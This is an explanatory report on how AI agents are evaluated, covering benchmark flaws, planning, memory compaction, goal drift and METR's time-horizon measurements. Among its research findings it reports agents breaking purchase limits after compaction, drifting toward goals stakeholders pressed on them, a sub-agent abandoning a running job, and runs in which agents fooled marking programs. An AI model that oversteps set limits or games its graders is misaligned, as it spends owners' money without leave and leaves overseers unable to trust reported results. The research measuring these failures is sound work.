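| Simular Sai | 73.0% | 28.25% | Reported by Simular, which helped to create the test |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 77.9% | 41.7% | Anthropic modified some tasks and the grading |

The last two rows come from the leaderboard kept by Steel.dev, which warns that Fable's result is not directly comparable with the others. Progress since June has been fast, but these figures are not a reliable way to rank the systems.

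The strict score is closer to what an employer needs, since an expenses claim with the right receipts but the wrong account code will probably be sent back. The score may be a little harsh, because people also miss details. *OSWorld 2.0* doesn't give a human success rate, although two people worked through every task to confirm that it was possible.

Newer tests concentrate on work across several applications. One is AutomationBench, which Fame Systems' *IT Trends & Tips for Users* describes as a simulation of multi-step office tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 18.1% on it and GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4%. Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports 53.9% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 51.4% for Claude Fable 5.2 on what appears to be the same test. GPT-6 Astra scored 59.3% on Agents' Last Exam, which covers professional work and lets agents use code and other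 tools as well as the screen. Rojas's *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's successor scored 5.2 points higher at less than a third of the cost.

Results are weaker on a real organisation's own work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met the standard the organisation expects of an employee. This is only one small organisation, but the tasks came from people who needed the results.

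### What a copied website leaves out

Test designers copy websites so that they can compare agents fairly. *OSWorld 2.0* runs its own versions of 31 web services because live sites change their layouts, block automated visitors and can't be reset to the same state for every agent.

But those inconveniences are much of what makes the web an open environment. On a copied restaurant site, no other customer takes the last booking. The copy also usually lacks new designs, deceptive pages and owners who refuse to admit agents. OpenAI's result for Astra comes from an even more closed setting, because it excludes every task that needs the internet. High scores on copies show that an agent can operate websites, but they are only weak evidence that it can cope with the public internet, as Newman demands.

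Tests on live sites have the opposite problem. AssistantBench consists of questions that agents must answer from the open web. Dong and colleagues checked 23 failures and found that 5 were not the agent's fault. In one, an agent looking for somewhere to eat got an error on one search engine and then a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors, on another. Excluding such cases gives a fairer measure of the agent, but the search still failed for the user.

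Agents do very well on live sites when they only have to read. GPT-6 Astra scored 91.5% on BrowseComp, which tests whether agents can find obscure facts online but doesn't require them to change anything on a site.

### How faulty test items distort scores

Dong and colleagues checked 150 runs that five tests had marked as failures. Two language models reviewed every run, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed. The tests' verdict was wrong in 15.3% of the runs (plausible range 10% to 22%). In 10.7% of the runs, the agent had succeeded but the checking program rejected its answer. In another 4.7%, the task was impossible. In one OSWorld task, the agent had to report the battery level of a simulated computer that had no battery.

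The rate of wrong verdicts depended on how each test checked the work. WebArena, which often compares an agent's answer with an expected text, wrongly failed 5 of 23 runs. WorkArena, which checks the records in a business application, gave no wrong verdicts in 24 runs. The samples are small, but they support the earlier point about looking for a changed record.

If 10.7% of the failures a test records are really successes, an agent that scores 50% has completed about 55% of the tasks. At a score of 90%, the same error rate adds only one point. However, faulty tasks probably make up a growing share of failures as agents improve, because better agents solve more of the sound tasks and still fail the faulty ones. Small gaps between the leading systems' scores on an old test may therefore mean little.

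Checker errors can also raise scores. In an example from *OSWorld 2.0*, a task asks for the shortest walking route, and a checker that looked only at the stops along the way would accept a driving route. Dong and colleagues examined only recorded failures, so they can't say how common undeserved passes are.

Even careful benchmark designers miss faults. XLANG Lab, which created OSWorld, spent more than 400 hours checking it before release and still received about 300 reports of problems. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026), which audits a test of command-line work, recommends confirming that a known correct solution passes reliably within the test's limits. Scores from before and after a repair are not fully comparable, because the repair slightly changes what the test measures.

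## Planning, memory and keeping to a goal

An agent that can fill in one form correctly may still lose track of a job that takes hundreds of steps. Newman's first requirement was that agents pursue a goal coherently for hours, and eventually for months. The record of that much work won't fit in a model's context window, so the system needs a way to preserve the goal from one stretch of work to the next.

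*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,547 papers on long-running agents and found that researchers often confuse three independent properties. A task is long if it takes many actions. A context is long if the model can take in a lot of text at once. A system has lasting memory if information from one step or session is still available in a later one.

An agent with a tiny context window could check a restaurant's website for a free table every hour for a month, because each check needs only the date and the size of the party. A model whose context window can hold several novels may start each conversation with no memory of the last. A chatbot that stores a customer's vegetarian diet has lasting memory, even if it only answers single questions.

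### Four ways to plan

Suppose an office manager gives an agent three days to organise the whole dinner for forty: the room, the menu, the flowers and a projector for the speeches.

The agent could write a complete plan before doing anything. This takes little compute because the model plans only once, and the manager can read the plan before the agent spends any money. The plan fails if it rests on a false assumption, for instance that the room has a kitchen. According to Chen and colleagues' survey, plans that models write in advance routinely include steps that turn out to be impossible.

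The usual alternative is to alternate between planning and acting, as in the loop described earlier. Such an agent can adapt to the missing kitchen immediately, but the model has to process its tool descriptions and history again at every step, and the agent can focus too much on the next step and neglect the overall task.

In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) compared these two methods on about 3,000 questions that required database queries or Wikipedia searches. One version of the agent wrote a full plan and revised it only when a tool call failed. The other chose each call after seeing the previous result. The researchers ran every question three times with each of four models. In 17 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, the two versions' accuracy was within four percentage points. The full plan typically used a half to a third as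 many tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The difference was greatest when the agent had many tools. On one set of database questions, GPT-5-mini read about 21,000 tokens per question with a full plan and 97,000 step by step.

The exceptions were Qwen3-235B, which scored 10 points higher working step by step on the Wikipedia questions, and Gemini 3 Flash, which scored 15 and 17 points higher with full plans on two of the database sets. Gemini tended to repeat failed calls word for word when it worked step by step. It repeated a call on 45.5% of the Wikipedia questions, compared with 5.9% when it had a full plan.

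These results apply to well-defined questions about stable data, and Otani and colleagues think step-by-step planning may still be better for exploratory work. Their agent replanned only when a call returned no valid result. A restaurant page with last year's prices is a valid result, so an agent with the same rule would continue with the wrong budget.

An agent can also develop several possible plans, score them and pursue the most promising. Chen and colleagues describe a chemistry system that searches this way because it has 137 tools, and the right one often depends on results it doesn't have yet. This method uses the most computing power and needs a reliable way to score each option. It also works poorly on live websites, where trying out several plans could mean paying a deposit at each restaurant the agent is comparing.

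An agent with a model of its environment can avoid that problem by trying its actions in a simulation first. *Agentic World Modeling* (Chu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of this ability: predicting the result of one action, simulating a whole sequence before acting, and revising the model when its predictions fail. But someone has to build or train the model, and small errors in each simulated step add up, so a long simulation can differ greatly from what the real site would do.

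Chen and colleagues argue that whether an agent should plan a whole task in advance or decide each step as it goes depends mainly on how predictable the environment is, though they admit that nobody has tested this cleanly. If they are right, an agent might plan an expenses claim in full but search for a restaurant step by step. Many programming agents already combine the two methods.

An agent's plan has to keep influencing what it does, whichever planning method it uses. In *Plans Fade Fast*, Mehta and Datta (2026) replayed identical sequences of actions through two Llama 3.1 models, with and without the exchange in which the agent made its plan, and compared the models' internal states. In the larger model, the difference shrank about fourfold between the first action after the plan and the second. Both models are old, and the drop doesn't prove that the plan was lost, since the earlier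 actions already reflected it. But it supports their advice to preserve the wider state of the task and not just the plan.

### What happens when the window fills up

The dinner agent's history grows with every menu it reads, and a long enough task will fill any context window. *MEMENTO* (2026) points out that a larger window only postpones this problem, and that models make poorer use of information in long inputs.

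**Compaction** is the standard way to shorten an agent's history. When the history passes a set length, the harness has a model summarize the older part, then replaces that part with the summary. On a long job this happens repeatedly, so later summaries are partly summaries of summaries. A variant called context folding also keeps every message since the latest summary, which takes more room but preserves the exact wording of recent events.

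*CarryOn* (2026) contrasts two ways to decide what information an agent should keep: using a separate context manager to prepare the agent's input, and training the agent to manage its own memory. A separate manager can work with a model without retraining it, but has to predict what the agent will need later.

**External notes** are facts that the agent stores in a file or database outside the context window, such as "florist quoted $95, valid until Thursday". Later, the harness searches the notes and adds the best matches to the prompt. Notes preserve exact details for as long as necessary, but they only help if the search finds them. A search for "projector hire" might miss a note about spending limits, because the two have few words in common. Notes can also become outdated. Chen and colleagues cite a test in which facts changed over time, and seven memory systems averaged only 27.9%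 accuracy. Strangers may also plant false notes, which is a separate security problem.

**Work logs** record what the agent has done. An entry such as "emailed the restaurant at 14:10, no reply yet" stops the next session from sending the same email. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (Nijkamp, Pakhomov and colleagues, 2026) uses two files: a short description of the current state, which the agent rewrites each time, and a journal, to which it only adds entries. After an interruption, the agent reads the state file first but trusts the journal if it is more recent.

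**Handover** happens when a new session continues the work or the agent gives part of it to a sub-agent. The new session or sub-agent starts with an empty context window and has only the information it receives. In Nijkamp and colleagues' system, it receives a written brief with the task, the goal, the files to read, the constraints and the result to return. If the brief leaves out a constraint, the sub-agent has no way to know it exists.

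### How a spending limit disappears

On the first day, the office manager tells the agent to ask before making any single purchase over $100. The florist suggests an arrangement for $140, so the agent asks, and the manager picks one for $95.

On the second day, the agent reads dozens of menus and supplier pages, and the harness compacts the history. The new summary reads: "Room booked for Friday, 40 guests. Menu agreed. Flowers ordered, $95. Still needed: projector, name badges." This is accurate and useful for finishing the job, but it omits the spending limit.

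On the third day, the agent finds a projector for $180 and buys it. Nothing in its context indicates that it should have asked first. The manager, who saw the agent respect the limit on the first day, has no warning either.

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026; a different Chen from the survey's) measured how often this happens. Each test session began with a rule, continued with ordinary work and ended with a request that would naturally lead the agent to break the rule. A program then checked the agent's final action for the forbidden effect. Chen used nine rules, including a $100 limit on purchases, and ran each test three times on each of seven models, for a total of 1,323 sessions with all the variations. The table shows how often agents took the forbidden action.

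| Model | Rule never given | Rule in full view | After compaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 37% | 0% | 59% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 48% | 0% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 56% | 0% | 41% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48% | 0% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33% | 0% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 63% | 0% | 4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 44% | 0% | 0% |
| All seven | 47% | 0% | 30% |

Agents broke the $100 limit in 43% of sessions after compaction. Each model's figure is based on only 27 sessions, so small differences between models mean little.

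Agents seem to break rules because the rules are missing from the summary, rather than because the history is long. GLM-5.1 never broke a rule that was visible in an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. When Chen gave it a summary without the rule, it broke the rule 60% of the time. When the rule was added back to the same summary, it never did. GLM's perfect score in the table also appears to be due more to good summaries than to the agent's caution. When it worked from DeepSeek's summaries, it broke company rules in 53% of sessions.

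Violations rose by 50 percentage points for company rules like the spending limit, but by only 6 for general safety norms against actions that models often refuse anyway, such as deleting a live database. Training makes a model somewhat reluctant to delete databases, but it can't have taught the model one office's spending limit.

The 30% figure isn't an estimate of how often agents break rules at work, because every session ended with a request that invited a violation and Chen deliberately kept the summaries very short. In a separate test, raising the length limit from 15 words to 300 cut violations from 28% to 7%. But violations reached 78% after four rounds of compaction, and a job lasting several days could easily involve more.

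The simplest remedy is for the harness to copy the rule back into the context, word for word, after every compaction, which Chen calls constraint pinning. Pinning reduced violations to zero for all seven models and added about 47 tokens. In a separate check, agents using it still completed 99% of the permitted actions. Putting the rule in the system message, which holds standing instructions that many harnesses never compact, worked equally well.

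But pinning only works for rules that somebody can identify and quote, and an instruction like "Keep it modest, like last year" would be hard to pin. For a fixed limit like $100, a payment tool that rejects larger charges would be safer than pinning, because it works even if the rule never reaches the model.

### Do agents lose the goal itself?

Agents might also drift from the goal itself, not just from the limits attached to it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Technical Report* by giving agents one goal and then exposing them to competing ones. All of the agents drifted to some degree, apparently partly because they increasingly copied the pattern of their own earlier actions as the context grew longer.

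*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with newer models. The agent manages a simulated investment fund and is told to maximise profit, while news and messages from stakeholders press it to cut emissions instead. The paper measures drift as 0.5 − 0.5 × (*G* − *O*)/*T*, where *G* is the money in shares that serve the goal, *O* is the money in shares that serve the opposing goal, and *T* is the total budget. Drift ranges from 0, when the whole budget is in shares that serve the goal, to 1, when it is all in shares that serve the opposing goal.

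Over 30 steps, only the oldest model, GPT-4o-mini, drifted noticeably from its goal. But when other models took over its portfolio and history for ten more steps, several continued in the wrong direction. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. Unclear instructions were part of the problem, as GPT-5-mini recovered fully only when the prompt stated that the budget included shares the fund already held.

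This makes handovers difficult, because a short brief may omit a rule and a full transcript may pass on the previous agent's bad habits. Menon and colleagues found that the effect varied a lot between their fund and a simulated emergency room, so it is hard to say how common it would be in an office.

Drift can also begin with a reasonable subtask. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that keep searching after they have found what they need, and checking agents that reject good work because their role is to find faults. *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (2026) distinguishes between cases where the goal is no longer in the agent's context and cases where it is still there but the agent no longer connects it to the right object. The dinner agent might still have the $100 limit in its notes but apply it to flowers. Pinning wouldn't fix that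 unless the pinned note also specified what the limit covered.

The most recent evidence on long runs is encouraging. In *3D GameDev Arena*, Bai, Jian and colleagues (2026) had agents build 108 browser games from written specifications. A typical build took between 2.6 and 7.9 hours, depending on the agent, and the harness compacted the history several times. A language model reviewed a sample of actions from each quarter of the run and rated 96% to 100% of them as still serving the task, with no decline towards the end.

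On the largest games, GPT-6.1 Sol followed its original plan less closely in the last quarter (91.4% of actions). Nearly all the departures served the goal, and the agent typically made them because the task had grown since it wrote the plan. In most of its lapses, Kimi K3 violated instructions about how to work, for example by starting to code when told only to plan.

Together with Chen's results, this suggests that current agents are more likely to lose track of the conditions attached to a job than of the job itself. An agent can see its goal in a half-built game, but it can't see a spending limit in a half-organised dinner. However, nobody tried to get the game-building agents to build something else, as someone might on the open web. Keeping to the goal also didn't guarantee good work, since the best agent scored only 64.7 out of 100 on tests of whether its games met the specification.

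### Ten days on one research result

Nijkamp and colleagues at Salesforce published the architecture with the two log files in September 2026, along with an account of a ten-day run. Their agent had to reproduce a published finding about reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from the outcomes of its own attempts. Training collapses if the attempts come from too old a version of the model, but a statistical correction can prevent this. The agent reproduced both effects at two model sizes, with a person checking in once a day.

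The agent worked in short sessions, each started by a clock. It first read the state file, the person's earlier decisions, the plan, the open questions and the details of current experiments. It then applied rules it had set in advance, such as when to stop a failing experiment, decided what to do next and delegated the work. Before finishing, it updated the state file and chose when to wake again. The harness kept the session open until the file was up to date. To save space, the main agent never read more than 40 lines of any log or source and left the rest to sub-agents.

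The run took 211 cycles, 47 context resets and 438 sub-agent sessions. The agent referred 25 matters to the person, or two to three a day, and there were nine decisions that only the person could make.

Some of the work went badly at first. After three sub-agent sessions, one training process was taking 958 seconds per step for no known reason. The main agent then listed six possible causes and gave a sub-agent new directions every half hour, and the time fell to 180 seconds. A reviewer with no knowledge of the earlier conversation found that a planned test could be passed without solving the problem, so the agent rebuilt the test.

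In another case, a sub-agent stopped before the job it was watching had finished, which left expensive hardware idle. The agent added a warning to every later brief, but it happened again. The problem stopped only when the harness began blocking sub-agents from leaving a running job. As with the spending limit, enforcing the rule in software worked more reliably than writing it in the instructions.

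Nijkamp and colleagues call the run an existence proof, which seems right. It shows that an agent can keep a project going for ten days, but it was a single run and was not compared with a simpler harness. The target was also a published result, so the agent knew what success would look like, whereas an agent organising a marketing campaign would not.

### Is it the model or the harness?

Nijkamp and colleagues conclude that the ability to work for days comes from the harness rather than the model. This must be true in one sense, because a model can't use a fact that is neither in its training nor in its current input. But it doesn't follow that the harness matters more than the model for how well the work goes.

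Results from SWE-bench, a test in which agents fix real software faults, suggest that the harness matters less as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the harness, while scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 combined ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. Within one harness, replacing 3.5 Sonnet with Opus 4 raised the score from 49.0% to 73.2%. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) found that these specialised products did no better than METR's general harnesses with Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.

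Other tests still show that the harness has a large effect. *Mingbird* (2026) cites a comparison on GAIA, a test of general assistant tasks, in which changing the harness moved the same model's score by up to 28 points. In *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried four harnesses with four models on six benchmarks, and the ranking of the harnesses changed with both the model and the task. A firm therefore can't assume that the best harness for one model will suit another.

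Memory may be the most useful part of a harness. *Harness Engineering* (2026) cites an experiment on programming tasks in which long-term memory raised scores by 5.6 points and better tools raised them by 3.3, while changing only the system prompt lowered them by 2.3. Most of these tests are far shorter than a ten-day project, so they probably understate the value of memory.

Chen's summaries show why the effects of the harness and the model are hard to separate. The harness controls when to compact, but a model writes the summary, and the choice of model greatly affected whether the rules survived. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), which tested agents on reproducing scientific results, similarly concludes that the harness limits which solutions an agent can try and the model determines how well the agent uses them.

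Researchers are also training models to do some of the harness's work. Chen and colleagues describe MemPO, a 2026 method that trains a model to decide what to retain and what to summarise. Long tasks are hard to train on because a single reward after hundreds of actions shows little about which actions helped, so many researchers now also try to score the intermediate steps.

Another approach is to train a model on examples of long tasks. Zou, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence*, used a stronger model to produce 2,852 examples averaging 52.8 turns, compared with 4 to 16 in the other collections they examined. They checked that the tasks required exploration and testing, and rebuilt those in which the work was already done in the supplied files. Training on these examples improved the 27-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-27B by 14.2% on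 Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work, and by 11.7% on AutomationBench's office tasks.

The gain on office tasks suggests that some habits useful for long tasks carry over between fields. It is harder to tell how much the length of the examples contributed, because they also came from a stronger model and covered 25 professional fields. 53 turns is still short compared with the roughly one thousand model calls in a typical game build.

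The practical approach for a company choosing an agent today is to test the model and harness together on its own work. Researchers could find out which contributes more over several days by repeating the ten-day project with a weaker model in the same harness, and with the original model in a harness that only compacts the context.

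## How errors accumulate and how task length is measured

Even an agent that keeps track of its goal and limits will sometimes misread a date or click the wrong button. Unlike a short task, a long one gives it hundreds of chances to make such mistakes, and a single mistake can ruin the result.

### From one step to a hundred

Suppose the dinner for forty takes 100 steps, all of them necessary, and the agent gets each step wrong with probability *e*. If the errors are unrelated and the agent never repairs one, it completes *n* steps correctly with probability (1 − *e*)ⁿ. An agent that is right 99% of the time at each step completes all 100 steps in only 37% of attempts. At 99.9% per step, it succeeds in 90% of attempts. Over 1,000 steps, the better agent's success rate also falls to 37%. To succeed 90% of the time at that length, it could make only about one error in 9,500 steps.

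Real agents fix some of their errors. If an agent notices and fixes a share *r* of them, its chance of success becomes (1 − *e*(1 − *r*))ⁿ. The 99% agent then succeeds in 61% of attempts if it fixes half its errors and in 90% if it fixes nine in ten. Fixing nine in ten has the same effect on its success rate as making a tenth as many errors. An agent that booked a restaurant for the wrong Friday can compare the confirmation with the host's request and change the date, but it can't recover a non-refundable deposit.

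Checking can also introduce errors. If the agent's rechecking makes one correct step in 500 wrong, the 90% falls to 74%. Chen and colleagues cite research showing that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by reviewing it without outside evidence. Such evidence includes a confirmation email or a failed software test, but not the agent's own notes.

Errors also cause other errors, which the simple formula ignores. An agent that writes down the wrong date on the first day will order the flowers and the projector for that date too. Some behaviour described in the previous section has this pattern, such as Gemini 3 Flash repeating failed calls word for word, or agents continuing bad investments they had inherited.

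This clustering makes error-free runs more common. An agent that averages one error per 100 steps completes 100 steps without an error 37% of the time if its errors come singly. If they come in bursts of five, a burst starts only once every 500 steps on average, and 82% of 100-step runs have no errors. The runs that fail then contain several connected errors, which are probably harder to repair. An agent's average error rate per step is therefore not enough to predict how often it will finish long jobs. The alternative is to give agents whole tasks of different lengths and count how many they complete.

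### How METR measures task length

The best-known measurements of this kind come from METR. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines an agent's time horizon as the task length at which a fitted curve predicts the agent will succeed at a given rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human.

The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can mark the results. METR first pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do them as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that each task typically has about four human attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no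 usable timings and used an expert's estimate.

The agent then attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which it fooled the marking program, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

Here *p* is the probability of success and *t* is the time a human takes to do the task. A higher *α* means a more capable agent, and *β* sets how quickly success falls each time task length doubles. When *p* is 50%, the left side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(*α*/*β*). The 80% horizon is the shorter length at which the same curve crosses 80%.

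Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, from early 2025, had a horizon of about an hour.

METR needed harder tasks because agents had become too capable for the old ones. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those. By May, it was warning that any time horizon above 16 hours was unreliable. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, and that models remained weaker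 on work that required judgement.

### What a 27-hour horizon does not mean

The 27 hours measure how hard a task is, not how long an agent can work unattended. METR treats a thousand one-hour problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, so an agent that answers booking enquiries all summer is still doing short tasks. A mistake in one reply needn't affect the next.

The figure also doesn't show that an agent can do 27 hours of any job. The people METR times are new to the task, so an employee who knows the project might need much less time. METR expects time horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. The agents it tested also did worse on messier tasks, and their results dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole rather than by an automatic test.

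Transformer's *Against the METR graph* complained that people who share METR's chart often take it to mean that AI may soon replace much of the knowledge workforce. Some evidence suggests that this reading is too broad. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers, but cautioned that it might not have sped up in other areas. The two models at the top of Epoch AI's general capabilities index were among those that fell short in Hong's office test.

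### If agents failed at a constant rate

A firm deciding what to leave unchecked would want to know how long a task an agent can complete 80% or 99% of the time, not just half the time. One simple way to estimate this is to assume that an agent is equally likely to fail in every hour's worth of human work. If *h* is its 50% horizon, its chance of completing a task of length *t* is then

*S*(*t*) = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

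The philosopher Toby Ord proposed this model for METR's data in 2025. It uses the step-by-step formula with hours in place of steps. The chance of success halves with every additional *h* hours of task length, so *h* is a half-life, as in radioactive decay. An agent with a horizon of 27 hours would have about a 2.5% chance of failing in each hour of work. It would complete half of all 27-hour tasks and a quarter of 54-hour tasks.

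For any other success rate *q*, the longest task is *h* × log₂(1/*q*). With *h* at 27 hours, the model implies a horizon of about 8.7 hours at 80% success, 4.1 hours at 90%, and 23 minutes at 99%. These figures are calculated, not measured. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

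METR reports 80% horizons, so that part of the model can be checked. *tdko's Shortform* on LessWrong (tdo, 2025) repeats METR's figures for three AI models from 2025, all on METR's original set of tasks.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon implied by a constant failure rate | 80% horizon reported by METR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 137 minutes | 44 minutes | 25 minutes |
| o3 | 92 minutes | 30 minutes | 20 minutes |
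| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 28 minutes | 20 minutes |

The constant-rate model overestimated the 80% horizon in all three cases. METR's 80% horizons were between 18% and 23% of the 50% horizons, while the model implies 32%. If the ratio has stayed the same, an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours can do tasks of about five or six hours with 80% success. The error is probably larger at 99%. The logistic curve that fits GPT-5's two figures would put its 99% horizon at about half a minute, and the constant-rate model would put it at two minutes. Neither estimate is very reliable, because both are far outside the range METR thinks it can measure.

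METR has found that 50% and 80% horizons grow at similar rates, and expects the same at higher levels of reliability. Under the constant-rate model, the 99% horizon would need about six doublings to grow from 23 minutes to 27 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, an agent would reach 99% reliability on 27-hour tasks about 22 months after first completing half of them. If METR's steeper ratio is right, it would take longer.

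### Agents keep failing the same tasks

The constant-rate model also assumes that an agent is equally likely to fail any task of a given length, but METR's results for GPT-5 contradict this. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

On two-thirds of the tasks, GPT-5's six attempts either all succeeded or all failed. If each attempt had been an independent coin flip, this would have happened on only about 3% of tasks.

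Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems and all 228 tasks. When a system attempted a task several times, it either succeeded every time or failed every time in 83% of cases. METR's curve predicts about 60% if attempts are assumed to be independent.

Differences between tasks would also explain why METR's 80% horizons are shorter than the model implies. Suppose GPT-5 has a constant failure rate on every task, but its half-life is 35 minutes on half of them and 23 hours on the other half. Its average success rate is then 80% at 25 minutes and 50% at 137 minutes, which matches METR's figures. The hard tasks pull the average down quickly at first, and the easy ones slow its decline later. Other mixtures would fit these two figures too, so the match doesn't prove that this explanation is right. But it shows that a constant failure rate may describe one kind of work reasonably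 well even though it doesn't describe a mixture.

This limits how much retrying can help. If attempts were independent and each had a 50% chance of success, at least one of six would succeed 98% of the time. But GPT-5 would complete at most about two-thirds of tasks near its horizon, however often it retried, because it always fails the remaining third. Retrying also helps only if someone can tell which attempt worked, and a retry may be impossible if the first attempt has already sent an email.

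This pattern is easier to manage for a firm whose agent does the same few jobs every week, because the firm can find out which jobs the agent always completes and delegate only those. Past success is a weaker guide on the open web, where each restaurant's site, for example, is a little different.

None of this shows when in a run an agent goes wrong. METR's curve compares tasks of different lengths and doesn't follow an agent through a single task. Chen and colleagues list as an open question whether any general theory can predict how reliable agents will be over long tasks.

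### How firm are METR's numbers?

The growth in time horizons is better established than any one model's horizon. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted in late November, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons changed much more. METR averages only successful human attempts, so a task that several people failed can look shorter than it is. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's human times are all too high or too low by as much as individuals typically differ, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, and the true value of a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere between 12 and 62 hours.

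ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR biased the trend by giving its harder tasks to more skilled people. That would make the harder tasks look too short compared with the easy ones, and horizons would seem to grow more slowly than they do.

The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR revised its task set in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, while the estimates for two early versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. These changes shortened the doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Counting only models from 2024 onwards, it was 89 days. The 3.6 months reported in November, about 110 days, lies between these two figures. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.5 in January was 170 to 729 minutes, so small differences between leading models mean little.

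Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal jumps in the horizon represent equal progress. They estimated each task's difficulty from which AI systems had solved it, and compared that with how long the task took people. Difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly rose. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. By all twelve of their measures, their curve was better than METR's at predicting results on tasks left out of the fitting.

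The flat stretch mostly affects estimates for older models, and Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. Perhaps more importantly, they warn that difficulty may not keep rising at the same rate beyond 30 hours. If a model reliably completes 27-hour tasks, 100-hour tasks might be barely harder for it, or far harder.

The most serious challenge to METR's chart comes from data on real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares forecasts based on the chart with data OpenAI and Google have published on how their own staff use AI. At 80% success, Naam puts the forecast horizon at 26.7 hours in September, which is 133 times the figure for OpenAI's internal work and 177 times the figure for Google's. That would make the internal horizons about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

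Much of this gap comes from the forecast. Naam derived the 26.7 hours from a general index of AI capabilities, and that figure is close to the best 50% horizon METR measured two months later. A more realistic 80% horizon of five or six hours would still be 25 to 30 times OpenAI's internal figure, and Naam's own comparison for matched models gives 33 times.

Impossible requests could account for some of it. METR checks that its tasks have a solution, but staff may ask for things that no agent could do. If 15% of requests were impossible, an agent would need to succeed on 94% of the others to reach 80% overall. With a constant failure rate, that would cut its 80% horizon to about a quarter of its length. Naam considers this objection and still concludes that the charts mislead. Which explanation is right may not matter much to a firm, because its own staff will make impossible requests too.

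### Being right every time

Success rates usually describe a single attempt, but a firm that leaves an agent unsupervised needs it to be right repeatedly. One way to measure this is to ask each question several times and count the questions answered correctly every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) did this with 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants. Each of 18 models answered every question six times, without tools.

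The paper uses those six answers to calculate how often four drawn at random would all be correct. If a model gets five of six right, its single-try score is 83%, but its consistency score is 33%, because only 5 of the 15 possible sets of four exclude the wrong answer. The strictest measure requires four correct answers to each of the four variants, or sixteen in total.

The five best models scored between 96% and 98% on a single try, and averaged 86% when all sixteen answers had to be correct. The gap was much wider for some others:

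| Model | One try | Sixteen out of sixteen | Sixteen out of sixteen if every failure were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 70% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 49% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% | 23% |

The last column applies the formula from the start of this section to the single-try scores. All three models did far better than the formula predicts, because their wrong answers were concentrated on a few questions. On average across the 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

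Failures were concentrated on particular questions, though, not on particular skills. A model that failed one of the four variants in a family was only slightly more likely to fail the other three. If failures on the four variants had been unrelated, Gemini 4 Carbon would have scored 77.4%, close to its actual 80.5%. Among the twelve best models, most families with any failure had only one failed variant. A firm that tests its agent twenty times on one form may learn a lot about that form but little about another that looks similar.

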